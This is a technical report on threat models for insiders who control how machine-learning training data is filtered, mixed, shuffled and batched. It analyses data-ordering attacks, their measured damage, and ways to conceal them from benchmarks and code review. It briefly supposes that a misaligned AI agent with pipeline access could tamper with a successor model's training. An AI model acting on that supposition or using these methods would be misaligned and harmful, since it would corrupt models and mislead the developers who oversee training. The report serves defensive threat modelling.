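# Threat models for insiders who control data selection in machine learning training pipelines

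## How a training run picks its data and who can influence it

Machine learning means fitting a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing the behaviour out as rules. The program, called a model, contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs examples through the model in small groups and adjusts the parameters after each group so that the outputs fit the examples a little better. A large language model, which learns to predict the next piece of a text, can have billions of parameters and train on trillions of words. Data selection is the process of deciding which examples enter training, how often and in what order. People or software must make these decisions because more text exists than anyone wants to use, and it cannot all go in at once.

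A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they could do to it and what they would want. Most threat models for training data concern people who insert bad examples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes a different attacker, who leaves every example unchanged and interferes only with how training draws on them. Assessing this threat requires knowing where a pipeline draws its examples, and a modern pipeline does so in many places.

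### From the pool to the batch

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives figures for the early stages of data selection. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filtering scripts removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced the count to 9.7 billion. Among near-identical copies, the software kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a newer copy could displace an older page. At this scale, a rule that catches one page in a thousand removes about 250 million documents, so an odd-looking threshold in a script can have a large effect.

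Classifiers then sorted the surviving pages into 480 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. The developers next chose the mixture weights, which are the proportions to take from each topic and from each other source, such as code or academic papers. To do this they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicted test performance from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted performance. A page's quality determined how often it was repeated. In the report's illustration, the bottom 40 per cent of pages are dropped and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. A pool of about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) became a training mix of about 6 trillion. Mathematical web pages grew from 34 to 152 billion tokens, while Wikipedia and its sister textbooks shrank by about a third. These are ordinary, well-motivated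 engineering choices, but they mean that a quality score and a few weights determine whether the model trains on the tides page seven times or not at all.

The training pipeline then shuffles the data. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) fully describes one such shuffle, for a small language model whose training steps outsiders can replay and check. The order comes from pseudorandom generators, algorithms that turn a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. One generator picks which source supplies the next document, with odds that follow the mixture weights. A second shuffles each source's shards, the files that hold its data, and a third shuffles the documents inside each shard. Anyone with the seed and the lists of files can work out exactly where each document will fall, and whoever chooses the seed determines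 the order.

Many pipelines shuffle their data only partially. *RINAS* (Zhong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to big datasets not fitting in memory and to the slowness of fetching documents from random places on a disk. In its tests, a loader that managed about 1,000 samples a second on a small dataset fell to about 50 on a large one. The usual compromise is buffered shuffling, in which the software reads a stretch of data in sequence and shuffles only that stretch. The order of files on the disk therefore partly determines the order of training.

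*HobbyLM* (2026) shows how the order of training data can harm a model by accident, even when none of the documents are bad. The developers of a small language model had shuffling switched on, but their loader worked through one source after another, starting with educational web pages, then general web text, then code, and never reached the mathematics. Validation loss, a measure of error on text kept out of training, rose from 3.74 to 5.13 by the end of the run. After a later rescue phase, the model still averaged only 40.70 on seven tests, compared with 43.34 when the same data was properly interleaved. These are single runs of a model with about 140 million parameters, so the exact gap deserves little weight.

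After the shuffle, Donaghy and colleagues' software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. Our page may share its window with a recipe and half a legal notice. The windows are then grouped into batches, and each batch is used for one update of the model's parameters. For the smaller of the two *Olmo 3* models, a batch held about 4 million tokens, so one pass through the mix (an epoch) took a little over 1.4 million updates. Each batch is split among several processors, usually graphics chips (GPUs).

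The last stage before the update is prefetching, which keeps the processors from waiting on the disk. In PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025), the documentation for a widely used loading tool, a sampler chooses the examples. For an ordinary indexed dataset, it produces a list of index numbers, and worker processes fetch the matching examples, each keeping two batches ready by default. One setting delivers batches as they become ready instead of in sequence, so a slow disk can change their order. According to the documentation, this setting may skew the data that reaches training when the dataset is imbalanced.

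### What one update does to the model

When the tides page finally reaches the model, the software computes a loss: a number that is large when the model fits the example badly. For a language model the loss is high if the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. The software then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, which gives how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Moving the parameters a short way against the gradient lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this one batch at a time:

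$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla \hat L_k(\theta_k), \qquad \hat L_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch } k} L_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters before update $k$, $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Practical systems refine this rule, and some keep a running average of past gradients, so a batch keeps influencing the parameters after its own update. The learning rate also changes during a run, so the same gradient changes the parameters more at some points than at others. In *Olmo 3*, the rate rose for the first 2,000 updates and later fell to about a tenth of its peak.

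What developers really want to lower is the average loss over the whole training set, and a batch is a tiny sample of it. Why should its gradient be any use? The answer is a short piece of algebra. Suppose the data form $N$ batches and each is equally likely to come next. Then the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \hat L_{i}(\theta)\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \hat L_i(\theta) = \nabla \hat L(\theta),$$

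which is the gradient over the full dataset. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Any one batch may point in a poor direction, but the errors have no preferred direction and tend to cancel over many updates.

Now let somebody else set the odds, so that batch $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$. The expected gradient becomes

$$\nabla \hat L(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(p_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\nabla \hat L_i(\theta).$$

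The second term is zero when all the $p_i$ are equal and generally nonzero otherwise. A person who knows roughly how each batch moves the parameters can set the $p_i$ so that this term pushes the parameters in a chosen direction. At the extreme, one $p_i$ equals 1 and the selection is no longer random.

In a toy example, a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 5, and four training examples with values 0, 0, 10 and 10. The loss on an example of value $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$, so the gradient is $\theta - x$. The full-data gradient is zero because 5 already minimises the average loss. A random pair of examples gives a gradient of 5, 0 or −5, and the average over all six pairs is zero. But a selector who always supplies the two 10s, both genuine examples, produces a gradient of −5 at the first update and a negative gradient closer to zero at each later one. With a modest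 learning rate, the parameter therefore moves towards 10 in ever smaller steps.

Requiring each example to appear exactly once per epoch stops most of the drift in the toy case, but the order of the examples still affects the result. With a learning rate of 0.1, the pair of 10s followed by the pair of 0s leaves the parameter at 4.95, and the opposite order leaves it at 5.05, because the second gradient depends on where the first update left the parameter.

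Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "in practice this randomness is rarely tested or enforced". Some recent open projects keep much better records of data order. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of openly trained language models, computes its order from a seed on demand, and its released code can list the documents behind any step. *Puro-2B* (2026) instead describes writing the whole order to fixed files in advance and recording the random seeds. Neither practice makes the order random. The *Puro-2B* tools can turn the same pool into either an evenly mixed stream or a planned progression through the material, depending only on the order in which the data is written. A record shows that a run can repeat its order, but not whether somebody chose that order for a purpose.

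### Where someone can lean on the choice

The tides page passes at least seven points where a person or a program can influence the selection. The right-hand column of the table below shows who usually controls each point at a large developer. At a small one, the same engineer may control most of them.

| Point of influence | What someone there can decide | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
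| Filtering scripts | Which documents leave the pool | Data engineers, outside data suppliers |
| Mixture weights | How much of each source or topic enters, and how often it repeats | Data researchers, the lead of the training run |
| Seed | Which shuffle the run uses | The researcher who launches the run |
| Data loader | Order, grouping into batches, prefetching | Training engineers, maintainers of shared libraries |
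| Storage | Where files sit and how quickly they arrive | Storage administrators, the cloud provider |
| Operating system | How the machine handles requests for files | System administrators, the cloud provider |
| Job queue | When a run starts, stops or resumes, and on how many machines | Cluster operators, automatic schedulers |

Threat models can easily omit the lower rows. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how attackers on machine learning might collude, lists eight roles in a pipeline, including data owner, data provider, code provider and model trainer. None of these roles is defined as running the storage or the queue, so a threat model copied from that list would probably miss both. Shumailov and colleagues do include the operating system, the disk and the storage manager among the places where an attacker could operate, and add that different parties may control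 them.

A job queue holds no data, but it can change the sequence of batches a run trains on. Böther, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Zephon*, point out that current loaders hold a lot of intermediate state, such as partly filled windows, shuffle buffers and running counts for the mixture. If a more urgent job takes some of the machines and the run resumes on fewer, a standard loader can rebuild that state differently and silently produce a different sequence. When they trained a billion-parameter model on a standard loader and resumed it on different numbers of GPUs, the loss curves were visibly different. Their own loader removes the effect by fixing the sequence independently of the machines. They also cite a projection of one hardware failure every 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,000 GPUs, and an extra restart would hardly stand out among that many.

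### Insiders, integrity and availability

An insider here is any person or system with working access to one of those seven points. This includes employees, contractors, and the operator of a rented cloud. An outsider who has stolen an engineer's password also counts, because the pipeline runs the thief's commands as if they were the engineer's. So does an AI agent with permission to edit scripts or launch jobs, whether it acts on a bad instruction or pursues an aim its developers never intended.

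Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, sort these actors somewhat differently. They reserve "insider threats" for employees, who may be recruits of a foreign intelligence service, ideologues or people with a grievance. They put misaligned AI agents in a separate class, warning that such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor. That split is useful for thinking about motive, but what someone could do to a training run depends more on access, and the two classes have almost the same access. Banerjee and Aarne also note that executives can often override security controls, while junior engineers work directly on the pipeline and attract less notice.

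An attack can harm a training run's integrity or its availability. An integrity attack changes what the model learns, for instance by making it worse at one topic. An availability attack affects how fast the model learns, and whether it learns at all in the time allowed. Shumailov and colleagues use the terms in roughly this way, and count a lasting loss of accuracy as an integrity failure. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines availability in its taxonomy of attacks by whether users can get timely and reliable service from a system, and includes some attacks on training data under it. A classifier that is no better than guessing after training is therefore an integrity failure under the first definition and quite possibly an availability failure under NIST's, so comparing results across papers requires checking which definition each paper uses.

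The selection insider is often confused with people who carry out two related attacks. The first, data poisoning, means adding or altering training data to change what the model learns. The poisoner therefore needs some way to write to the data, whether from inside the developer or by planting text on a public website.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model acts normally on all other inputs. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the output they want.

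NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes control of training data, which it defines as inserting or modifying samples. The list has no entry for an attacker who only chooses among existing samples. The closest entry is control of source code, where NIST mentions the random number generator as something an attacker might change.

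## Stating what the insider can and cannot do

A threat statement is the part of a threat model that specifies what one attacker can and cannot change, what they know, how long they have, what they want and how well they must hide. For a selection insider, what they cannot do needs the most careful statement, because NIST's entry for control of training data covers only inserting or modifying samples. For example, in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), the attacker may alter or substitute up to a fixed number of training samples, but each poisoned sample must keep the original's position in the same batch. The certificate therefore does not cover anyone who can change the sampler, and a defender can tell this only because the paper states the assumption.

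### The powers, from weakest to strongest

The four-example model from the previous section (values 0, 0, 10 and 10, a parameter starting at 5, a learning rate of 0.1) shows how the powers differ. Suppose the honest shuffle pairs each 0 with a 10, so both gradients are zero and the parameter stays at 5. Reordering only swaps two batches with the same average, so the result does not change. With reshuffling, the insider can put the 10s in one batch and the 0s in the other, which ends the epoch at 4.95 or 5.05, depending on which batch comes first. With replacement, the insider can supply the two 10s twice and reach 5.95 in the same two updates. With subset selection, the insider can drop both 0s before training starts, and then every epoch moves the parameter towards 10 even if the shuffle is honest.

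Choosing the seed gives an insider less control in a real run than in this toy example, where four examples have so few possible orders that some seed will produce each of them. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion values, but just 13 batches have 6.2 billion possible orders. In a run with thousands of batches, an insider who picks the seed can choose from only a tiny, scattered sample of the possible orders and cannot design one to suit their purpose. They do gain plausible deniability, because the generator really did produce the order, so it will usually pass a test for randomness.

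A single seed often controls more than the shuffle. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) include the split between training and test data among the places where machine learning uses random numbers. An attacker who biases that split can keep particular samples, or a whole class, out of training. So if a single global seed also controls the split, the person who sets it has a weak form of subset selection, and the threat statement should name every generator the seed feeds. Prabhu and colleagues found no consensus among frameworks on how to set seeds, and some designs use a fixed string or the system time. Research on these attacks is recent, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) identified only two that exploited randomness in machine learning, one of which was batch reordering.

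Reshuffling does harm by changing which examples share a batch, but the literature describes it loosely. Shumailov and colleagues at one point define it as changing the order of data points inside batches. Taken literally, that would do almost nothing, because the gradient is an average over the batch and does not depend on order. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, call their attacker "order-only", but in the terms used here it is a reshuffler because it changes the make-up of the early batches. It picks up to 100 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and moves them to the front.

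| Power | Dataset | Count of each example | Contents of batches | Checks that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the seed | Same | Same | Different, as after any new shuffle | Most tests of whether the order looks random |
| Reordering | Same | Same | Same | Counts, and any inspection of batches one at a time |
| Reshuffling | Same | Same | Different | Comparison with the original dataset, counts |
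| Replacement | Same on disk | Different | Different | Comparison with the original dataset, number of updates |
| Subset selection | Pool the same, training set different | As planned, for the records kept | Ordinary | Anything that starts from the finished training set |

A high value in the count column is suspicious only if it exceeds the number of repeats that was planned. In *Olmo 3*, for example, the best pages can appear seven times by design. An insider who writes the plan will therefore pass this check. The top rung of the ladder also does not include all the powers of the rungs below it. A reshuffler can do anything a reorderer can, and replacement allows everything reshuffling does, but a subset selector has no control over timing. Subset selection still belongs at the top because the selector draws on a larger pool and the choice lasts for the whole run.

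Closer monitoring of batches would only partly fill the gaps in the last column. Tracking average brightness, for example, would expose a batch of only dark images, but reordering whole batches doesn't change any batch's average. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a model on the same arithmetic examples in four different orders, using each example equally often. The results ranged from near-perfect accuracy to no learning. According to LeDoux, even the gradient statistics within batches did not distinguish the structured orders from random ones.

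### Scheduling as a separate axis

Scheduling control does not fit on the ladder because it concerns when things happen, not which examples the run uses. A cluster operator may be able to pause a job without being able to read any records, and an engineer may fully control the sampler but have no control over the queue. The statement needs a separate line for scheduling because an insider may have it with any combination of the five powers. An insider with only this power can pass all the checks in the table, since the data, the counts and the planned order may all be intact while the run is late.

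In a badly built pipeline, an insider who controls timing also gets a crude form of control over selection. Böther and colleagues' restarted runs drew a different sequence of batches, and the PyTorch setting that delivers batches as they become ready lets a slow disk change their order. A good statement of what the insider can do records whether a restart or a delay can alter the sequence. An engineer can find out by causing each in a test run.

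### Knowledge, duration, goal and concealment

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to describe an insider's access on their own. NIST's black-box attacker may be able to query the model, while the black-box attacker in Shumailov and colleagues cannot, and sees only the batches going past. That attacker spends the first epoch collecting batches and training a surrogate model, then ranks the examples by the surrogate's loss and begins to interfere in the second epoch. A single-epoch run would end before this attack began to interfere, unless the insider could read the dataset beforehand. It is safer to list separately whether the insider can read the parameters, the losses, the architecture and the data, and from what date.

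The list should also cover whether the insider can react during training. An insider who must commit to a data order before launch is weaker than one who can watch the loss and adjust. Li and colleagues assume white-box access, and their method uses this access at each position in the sequence, where it restores a checkpoint, tries the candidate examples and keeps the one that moves the weights furthest in the harmful direction.

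An insider can affect a model with only brief access. Shumailov and colleagues confined one set of attacks to the tenth epoch and still saw effects 90 epochs later, so a threat model should not exclude an engineer because they had access for only a day. It should specify when in the run the insider has access, as well as for how long, because the learning rate changes during training.

The words "integrity" and "availability" can be confusing when used to describe the insider's goal, as the previous section explained, and Li and colleagues add to the confusion by classifying a loss of accuracy under availability. Banerjee and Aarne draw a clearer distinction between sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which embeds behaviour that serves the attacker, such as a political slant, a backdoor or a hidden loyalty. A measurable goal, such as "five points worse on questions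 about tax law", is better still.

They consider sabotage relatively easy to catch with capability benchmarks, so a saboteur who needs to stay hidden must keep the damage small or narrow. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, put a number on this with the performance drop ratio:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\text{performance of the attacked model}}{\text{performance of the untouched model}}$$

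A threat statement can set a floor for the ratio of the model's accuracy with the attack to its accuracy without it, say 0.99, below which the developer would investigate. The fall from 95.93 to 95.04 per cent that Li and colleagues report gives a ratio of about 0.991, so it would just escape notice. Some insiders need no such floor, such as one who only wants a rival team to miss a deadline and so has to stay hidden only until then.

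### What the published schemes leave out

Suciu and colleagues built their scheme, FAIL, to stop papers from making silent assumptions about attackers. The letters stand for four dimensions:

- **Features**: which attributes of the examples the attacker can read.
- **Algorithms**: what the attacker knows about the learning method.
- **Instances**: which training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage**: which attributes the attacker can write.

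For each dimension, a reader asks whether the threat model sets a limit and whether the experiments test it. A relevant dimension with no stated limit counts as an implicit assumption. The descriptions of six of the nine attacks reviewed included nothing definite about leverage.

FAIL can understate what a selection insider can do. It formally defines leverage as the set $W = \{x_i : x_i \text{ is writable}\}$, where the $x_i$ are the features of an example. An insider who only reorders examples can't write any features, so $W$ is empty and the attacker counts as powerless, however much they know. Adding a second set to leverage, the positions in the training sequence that the insider can fill, would fix this. FAIL's four dimensions are still useful, as is the habit of checking for any that a threat model leaves unspecified.

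The newer scheme, in Duddu and colleagues' survey of collusion, describes an adversary with seven entries: objective, role, capability, optimisation, model knowledge, interaction and data knowledge. It divides knowledge much more finely than FAIL does. Data knowledge runs from no access through partial to full overlap with the training set. Optimisation separates adaptive attackers, who adjust to the model's outputs, from those who fix their plan in advance. But capability has only two values, honest-but-curious (follows the procedure and looks at whatever is visible) and malicious (departs from it), so a malicious engineer who can rewrite every record gets the same entry as one who can only shuffle them. Duddu and colleagues mention data ordering as a form of poisoning by a data owner or data provider, but leave it out of scope. That classification would misplace an engineer who maintains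 the sampler and provides no data.

Neither scheme has a field for duration. A usable statement of what the insider can and cannot do could combine FAIL's questions with the seven entries on knowledge and role, and add the ladder, scheduling, duration and concealment.

### Could this insider not simply change the data?

The statistician Andrew Gelman raised the obvious objection in a blog post, *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*. Anyone who can get in and modify the order of the training data, he wrote, "should be able to change the data too, no?" If he is right, the selection insider is a data poisoner, and a separate threat statement is unnecessary.

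One reply is that different parties often run different parts of the pipeline. The dataset may sit in storage that the training team can read but not write to, and a sampler that outputs only index numbers cannot alter a record. LeDoux raises a less familiar case, in which one model influences the training of another and might be allowed to order the training examples but not to write them.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so a developer who stores the hashes safely can detect an edited record years later. A commenter under Gelman's post gives the example of a system that reads all of Wikipedia. Large-scale changes to the pages would be easy to notice, but changing only the reading order leaves every page in place and adds nothing. A developer who recorded the seed and the order can compare them, so another commenter overstates the difficulty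 in calling tampering with order almost impossible to find afterwards, even with very detailed logs.

The same commenter makes a better argument with a hypothetical code change titled "make training more reproducible", which adds a single line that sets a seed. Most reviewers would approve that line but reject one that rewrote labels, so an insider with the same access to the same file could set the seed but not change the labels. The commenter assumes that a well-chosen seed could ruin a run or plant a backdoor, which is a much bigger claim than that the line would pass review.

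However, the objection holds in quite ordinary circumstances. At a small company, one person may administer the storage, the hashes and the loader, and can edit a record and then update its hash. The objection also holds for many loaders in larger organisations, because a loader usually fetches and prepares the records as well as choosing them. Malicious loader code could therefore alter an example in memory after the storage system has delivered a perfect copy, and the hashes on disk would still match. The known cases also tend to support Gelman. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) recounts a press report that an intern sabotaged model training by manipulating code, although few details are public.

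The objection can be tested for each role by asking what stops this person from editing a record and who controls that safeguard. If there is no answer, the statement of what the insider can do should include data poisoning. It should still mention control over data order, because an insider who can both edit and reorder records may prefer reordering, which leaves the records themselves unchanged.

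### A complete statement for a loader engineer

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The dataset contains 200,000 customer-service conversations, and the company trains for three epochs in batches of 64, which gives 3,125 updates per epoch. One engineer maintains the data loader and nothing else.

| Field | Entry |
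|---|---|
| Actor | The loader engineer, or any person or AI agent using the engineer's account |
| Powers | Choosing the seed, reordering, reshuffling, replacement |
| Outside their power | Subset selection; adding, editing or relabelling conversations; changing model code, settings or parameters |
| What enforces the limits | The data team fixes the list of conversations and keeps the hashes. The training program, which other people maintain, hashes each conversation as the loader hands it over and halts on a mismatch |
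| Scheduling | Can slow the delivery of batches; cannot start, stop or resume jobs |
| Knowledge of the model | Knows the architecture and the public model that training starts from; cannot read parameters or losses during the run |
| Knowledge of the data | Can read every conversation before launch |
| Ability to react | None: the release process freezes the loader code at launch |
| Duration | All three epochs |
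| Goal | Sabotage: worse answers about refunds, with other topics intact |
| Concealment | The change must pass a colleague's review, and the average test score must keep a PDR of at least 0.99 |

The other rows depend on the row on enforcement. Without the hash check at the point of delivery, the engineer could edit conversations in memory, and the statement would need to describe a data poisoner instead. If the training program also counted how often each conversation arrived and halted on any count other than three, the engineer could no longer use replacement, leaving the seed, reordering and reshuffling.

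This engineer cannot see inside the run, so their access would usually be called "black-box", but they can do more than that label suggests. The starting model is public, so they can start a surrogate from exactly the same parameters as the real model and practice on the real conversations for as long as they like before launch.

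## Estimating the harm from changing order alone

If someone counts how often the data loader delivers each example, an engineer who controls the loader can harm the model only by changing the order of the data. Estimating that harm requires knowing why SGD depends on order and how closely the published experiments resemble the training run in question.

### Why order matters

During an epoch of $N$ batches, the software computes each gradient at whatever point the earlier batches have left the parameters. Shumailov and colleagues expand those gradients around the parameters at the start of the epoch, $\theta_1$. If $g_j$ is the gradient of batch $j$ at that starting point and $H_j$ is its curvature there (how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move), the whole epoch changes the parameters by

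$$\theta_{N+1} - \theta_1 \approx -\eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N) + \eta^2 \sum_{1 \le k < j \le N} H_j\, g_k.$$

The sum in brackets is the same in any order. The second sum pairs each batch with every batch before it, and multiplies the later batch's curvature by the earlier batch's gradient. Swapping two batches swaps those roles, so the effect of order first appears in the term with the learning rate squared.

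Suppose a model has one parameter that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and two batches with losses $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $2(\theta+1)^2$. The gradients are $\theta-1$ and $4(\theta+1)$, or −1 and 4 at the start, so the first-order estimate after both batches is −0.3 in either order. If the first batch goes first, the parameter moves to 0.1, where the second batch's gradient is 4.4, and the epoch ends at −0.34. If the second batch goes first, the parameter moves to −0.4, where the first batch's gradient is −1.4, and the epoch ends at −0.26. The second-order term accounts for the whole difference from −0.3, since it is 0.01 × 4 × (−1) = −0.04 in the first case and 0.01 × 1 × 4 = 0.04 in the second.

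With a learning rate of 0.01, the gap between the two orders shrinks from 0.08 to 0.0008, while the first-order step shrinks only from 0.3 to 0.03. By this estimate, an insider gains most from controlling the order when the learning rate is high.

The effect of a batch order lasts if the insider repeats that order every epoch. In the example, the average loss is lowest when the parameter is −0.6. If the insider always puts the first batch first, the parameter's value at the end of each epoch settles at about −0.74. With the opposite order, it settles at about −0.57. With random shuffling, it would keep varying between the two.

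The expansion is more useful for explaining why order matters than for estimating the size of the effect. The terms it drops grow with $N^3\eta^3$, and in a real epoch of several thousand updates they may well be larger than the terms it keeps.

### When sorting enlarges the effect

An insider with thousands of batches needs a rule for arranging them. Shumailov and colleagues sort by loss, because examples that a model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients, and losses take less computation than gradients. They then work out when sorting from high to low makes the order-dependent term larger than a random order would.

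Their model has a single parameter. The batch gradients are independent random draws with mean $\mu > 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the curvature always lies between $m$ and $M$. Averaged over all pairs of batches, the second-order term under random ordering is at most $\mu M$. Under sorting it is at least $m(\mu + K\sigma)$, where $K$ is the average of the larger of two random draws, measured in standard deviations above the mean. Sorting is therefore sure to enlarge the term when $m(\mu + K\sigma) \ge \mu M$, which rearranges to

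$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \ge \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{M}{m} - 1\right).$$

The theorem as printed has $K$ in place of $1/K$. This looks like a slip, because the corresponding inequality in the proof multiplies $\sigma/\mu$ by $K$, as the derivation requires. Shumailov and colleagues' special case for normally distributed gradients also agrees with the derivation, with $K = 1/\sqrt{\pi}$ and a threshold of $\sqrt{\pi}\,(M/m-1)$. For normal gradients, the printed formula gives a threshold that is too low by a factor of $\pi$. If curvature varies twofold between batches, for example, the spread of the gradients has to be at least 1.77 times their mean, but the printed formula gives 0.56.

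The condition also predicts that reshuffling will do more harm than reordering. Averaging $B$ randomly chosen examples divides the spread of their gradients by $\sqrt{B}$, so the loader engineer's random batches of 64 have an eighth of the spread of single conversations. Reordering can only sort these batches, but reshuffling can group similar conversations into the same batch, which preserves most of the original spread without changing the mean. If the spread of single conversations were eight times the mean, random batches would have a spread-to-mean ratio of 1, below the 1.77 threshold, while batches of similar conversations would easily exceed it.

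Shumailov and colleagues found the same contrast in a small experiment without a neural network. They fitted a straight line, which has two parameters, to noisy points. When the points arrived one at a time, sorted by error, the parameters kept swinging around their best values, and a larger step size made the swings wider. With batches of four, the fit converged.

A larger second-order term doesn't always mean a worse model. In the two-batch example, sorting from high to low produces the order that starts more slowly, ending the first epoch at −0.26. But when repeated, that order settles closer to the minimum than the other. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, and it covers only one parameter and small steps, so measuring the size of the harm requires experiments.

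### Tests on photographs and news stories

Shumailov and colleagues attacked three training runs by ordering examples by loss in four ways: low to high, high to low, and two orders that alternate between the extremes. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the larger ResNet-50 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), and a small text classifier for 50 epochs on AGNews (news stories sorted by topic). The attacker ranked the data with a simpler surrogate model. For the CIFAR-10 run, for example, the surrogate was LeNet-5, a much older and weaker network.

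The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the range over the four rules.

| Dataset | Normal training | Reordering | Reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78.2 to 79.7 | 26.1 to 31.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51.5 to 54.0 | 18.0 to 31.4 |
| AGNews | 90.9 | 90.4 to 91.8 | 56.5 to 89.2 |

Reshuffling did more damage than reordering on all three datasets, as the theory predicts. On AGNews, reordering had no noticeable effect, but reshuffling the same stories caused a loss of between 2 and 34 points, depending on the rule used.

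The reshuffling figures for the two image datasets understate the harm because they come from each run's best epoch. That was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only collecting data. In nearly all later epochs, the models did little better than guessing, which gives an accuracy of about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100. A developer who kept the best checkpoint would have a model trained for only one epoch, and the last checkpoint would be unusable. One of the CIFAR-100 attacks had a reported training accuracy of 99.8 per cent but a test accuracy of 18.0 per cent, so a developer who monitored only training accuracy could miss the harm.

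On this evidence, hiding the model's losses from the insider gives little protection. The attacks worked even though the surrogates learned the data considerably less well than the targets did. In Shumailov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy fell severely whether or not the attacker had the model's real losses.

The availability test confined the attack to the tenth epoch of a ResNet-18 run. The most damaging version filled each batch with a single class, which requires only the labels and no surrogate model, and it set training back by more than 90 epochs. A milder attack, which sorted whole batches from low loss to high, still left accuracy about 3 points lower at epoch 100. The error bars show variation between batches, so they don't show how much the result would change with another seed. A team that noticed the drop promptly could restart from the ninth epoch's checkpoint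 and lose perhaps a day, so the harm depends largely on how long detection takes.

The same work describes backdoors made from unaltered data, but those depend on replacement.

### What happened when the data were fresh each epoch

The reordering figures in the table are much too high to use as a general estimate of the harm from changing order alone. In those runs, the attacker stored the batches from the first epoch and replayed them in a new order for the rest of training. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 12 points. An appendix reports runs in which the attacker drew fresh data every epoch, and there reordering mostly lowered accuracy by less than 2 points and in some cases raised it. Reshuffling caused severe damage in both setups.

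Replaying stored batches changes more than their order. Ordinary training regroups the images every epoch and crops and rotates them at random, so the network rarely gets exactly the same picture twice. A stored batch keeps the same images, crops and rotations each time it is replayed. Since the baseline was ordinary training, the 12 points combine the effect of sorting with the effect of reusing identical batches. Replaying the stored batches in random order would separate the two.

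So "can reorder batches" is too vague for a threat model. The smaller figure probably applies to an insider who can only rearrange the batches that an honest sampler produces each epoch. An insider who can keep batches and serve them again can also turn off the reshuffling between epochs. This is a stronger power, and the threat statement should list it separately.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of any of these experiments.

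### The part played by batch normalisation

Batch normalisation may cause some of the damage to the image networks. During training, it rescales the signals inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch. At test time, it uses running averages from training instead. This works when every batch is a fair sample, but if the batches are sorted, the network is trained with one set of statistics and tested with another. Standard ResNets, including the two that Shumailov and colleagues attacked, use batch normalisation.

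Researchers knew about the weakness well before anyone described it as an attack. *Batch Renormalization* (2017) reports that a network reached only 67 per cent accuracy when each training batch held two images from each of 16 classes, out of 1,000 in total. Accuracy improved when the test batches had the same make-up and the network normalised them with their own statistics, so the paper concludes that the network had overfitted to the composition of its batches. A modified form of batch normalisation fixed the problem. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) reports that non-random batches hardly affected a variant that also normalises over groups of channels. In *Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches* (2019), long runs of single-class batches, much like those in the tenth-epoch attack, gave "totally unsatisfactory" results until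 the normalisation was changed.

Batch normalisation may also help explain the stored-batch result. Wu, Yun and Sra (2023), in *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization*, compared reusing a single shuffle in every epoch with reshuffling each epoch. They proved that in certain networks with batch normalisation the single shuffle can lead to a distorted solution or to divergence, and that reshuffling avoids both. Replayed batches resemble the single shuffle because the same images are batched together every time.

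Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation. The AGNews classifier, as Shumailov and colleagues describe it, consists of averaged word vectors and three plain layers, with no normalisation, yet reshuffling still lowered its accuracy by up to 34 points. The straight-line fit had no normalisation either. Repeating the CIFAR-10 attack on a ResNet with a different kind of normalisation would show how much of the collapse batch normalisation causes, but there seems to be no published test of this. The answer matters for language models because nearly all of them are transformers, which usually normalise each token's signals separately and so have no batch statistics to distort.

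### How bad the worst order can be

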